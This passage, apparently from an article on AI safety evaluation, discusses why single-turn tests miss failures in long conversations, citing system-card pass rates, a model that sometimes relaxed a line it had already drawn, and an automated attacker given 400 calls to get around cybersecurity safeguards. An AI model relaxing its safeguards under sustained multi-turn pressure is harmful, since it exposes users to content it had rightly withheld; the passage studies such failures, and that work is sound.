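This gives *n* ≈ 73. If the test conversations were much shorter than 73 replies, repeated chances alone would not explain the drop. But the card's section on these tests doesn't state how many turns the conversations had. The two columns also use different standards and requests, and the 60 percent figure has a 14-point margin of error.

Anthropic's reviewers did describe something closer to erosion, observing that the model "sometimes relaxed a line it had already drawn". The problem was not pervasive in Anthropic's testing, but the company lists sustaining a judgment over a long conversation as an area for improvement. The Opus 5 card also describes the reverse pattern, in which the model gave detailed research on how child abusers gain a victim's trust when the request seemed well-meant, then refused in later turns as signs of bad intent accumulated.

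Models don't always score much lower on conversations than on single requests. Anthropic (2026) reports in its Transparency Hub, a website with summaries of its system cards, that Claude Haiku 5.5 responded safely to every harmful single request about elections and behaved appropriately throughout 99 percent of conversations on that subject. The website gives no pass rate for Claude Opus 5.5 in multi-turn tests on eating disorders. It only describes the results, mentioning shorter and warmer replies, for example.

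*protecting well being of users*, an unofficial copy of an Anthropic post, reports that the company had models continue older real conversations from the middle. Claude Opus 4.5 responded acceptably in 91 percent of cases, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 73 percent and the older Claude Opus 4.1 in 36 percent. This tests whether a model can recover from a history it did not create, much as the takeover experiments did with GPT-4o mini's trades. It doesn't show whether the model would have produced such a history itself.

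OpenAI also reported over 95 percent reliability without giving the length of the conversations. Readers can't tell from either company's single pass rate whether failures cluster in the first few rounds or appear only after fifty. To show this, developers would have to publish the length of their test conversations and the share of first failures in each round.

Long tests are feasible. In ExploitBench, a hacking benchmark described in the Fable 5.1 card, the model gets up to 300 turns per attempt. In another test, an automated attacker gets up to 400 calls to the model to try to get around its cybersecurity safeguards. But the attacker can return to an earlier point and try again, so the 400 calls don't necessarily form one long conversation.

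Regulation may not ensure that tests cover long conversations. The EU's AI Act and its 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI both make evaluation part of assessing systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks from the most capable models. According to Salmani and Lewis, neither explicitly addresses the limits of single-turn tests. They recommend that any benchmark used to demonstrate compliance specify which real conditions it represents. For a chatbot, those would include the conversation's length in rounds and tokens, how the user behaves, and whether the model wrote the earlier replies itself.
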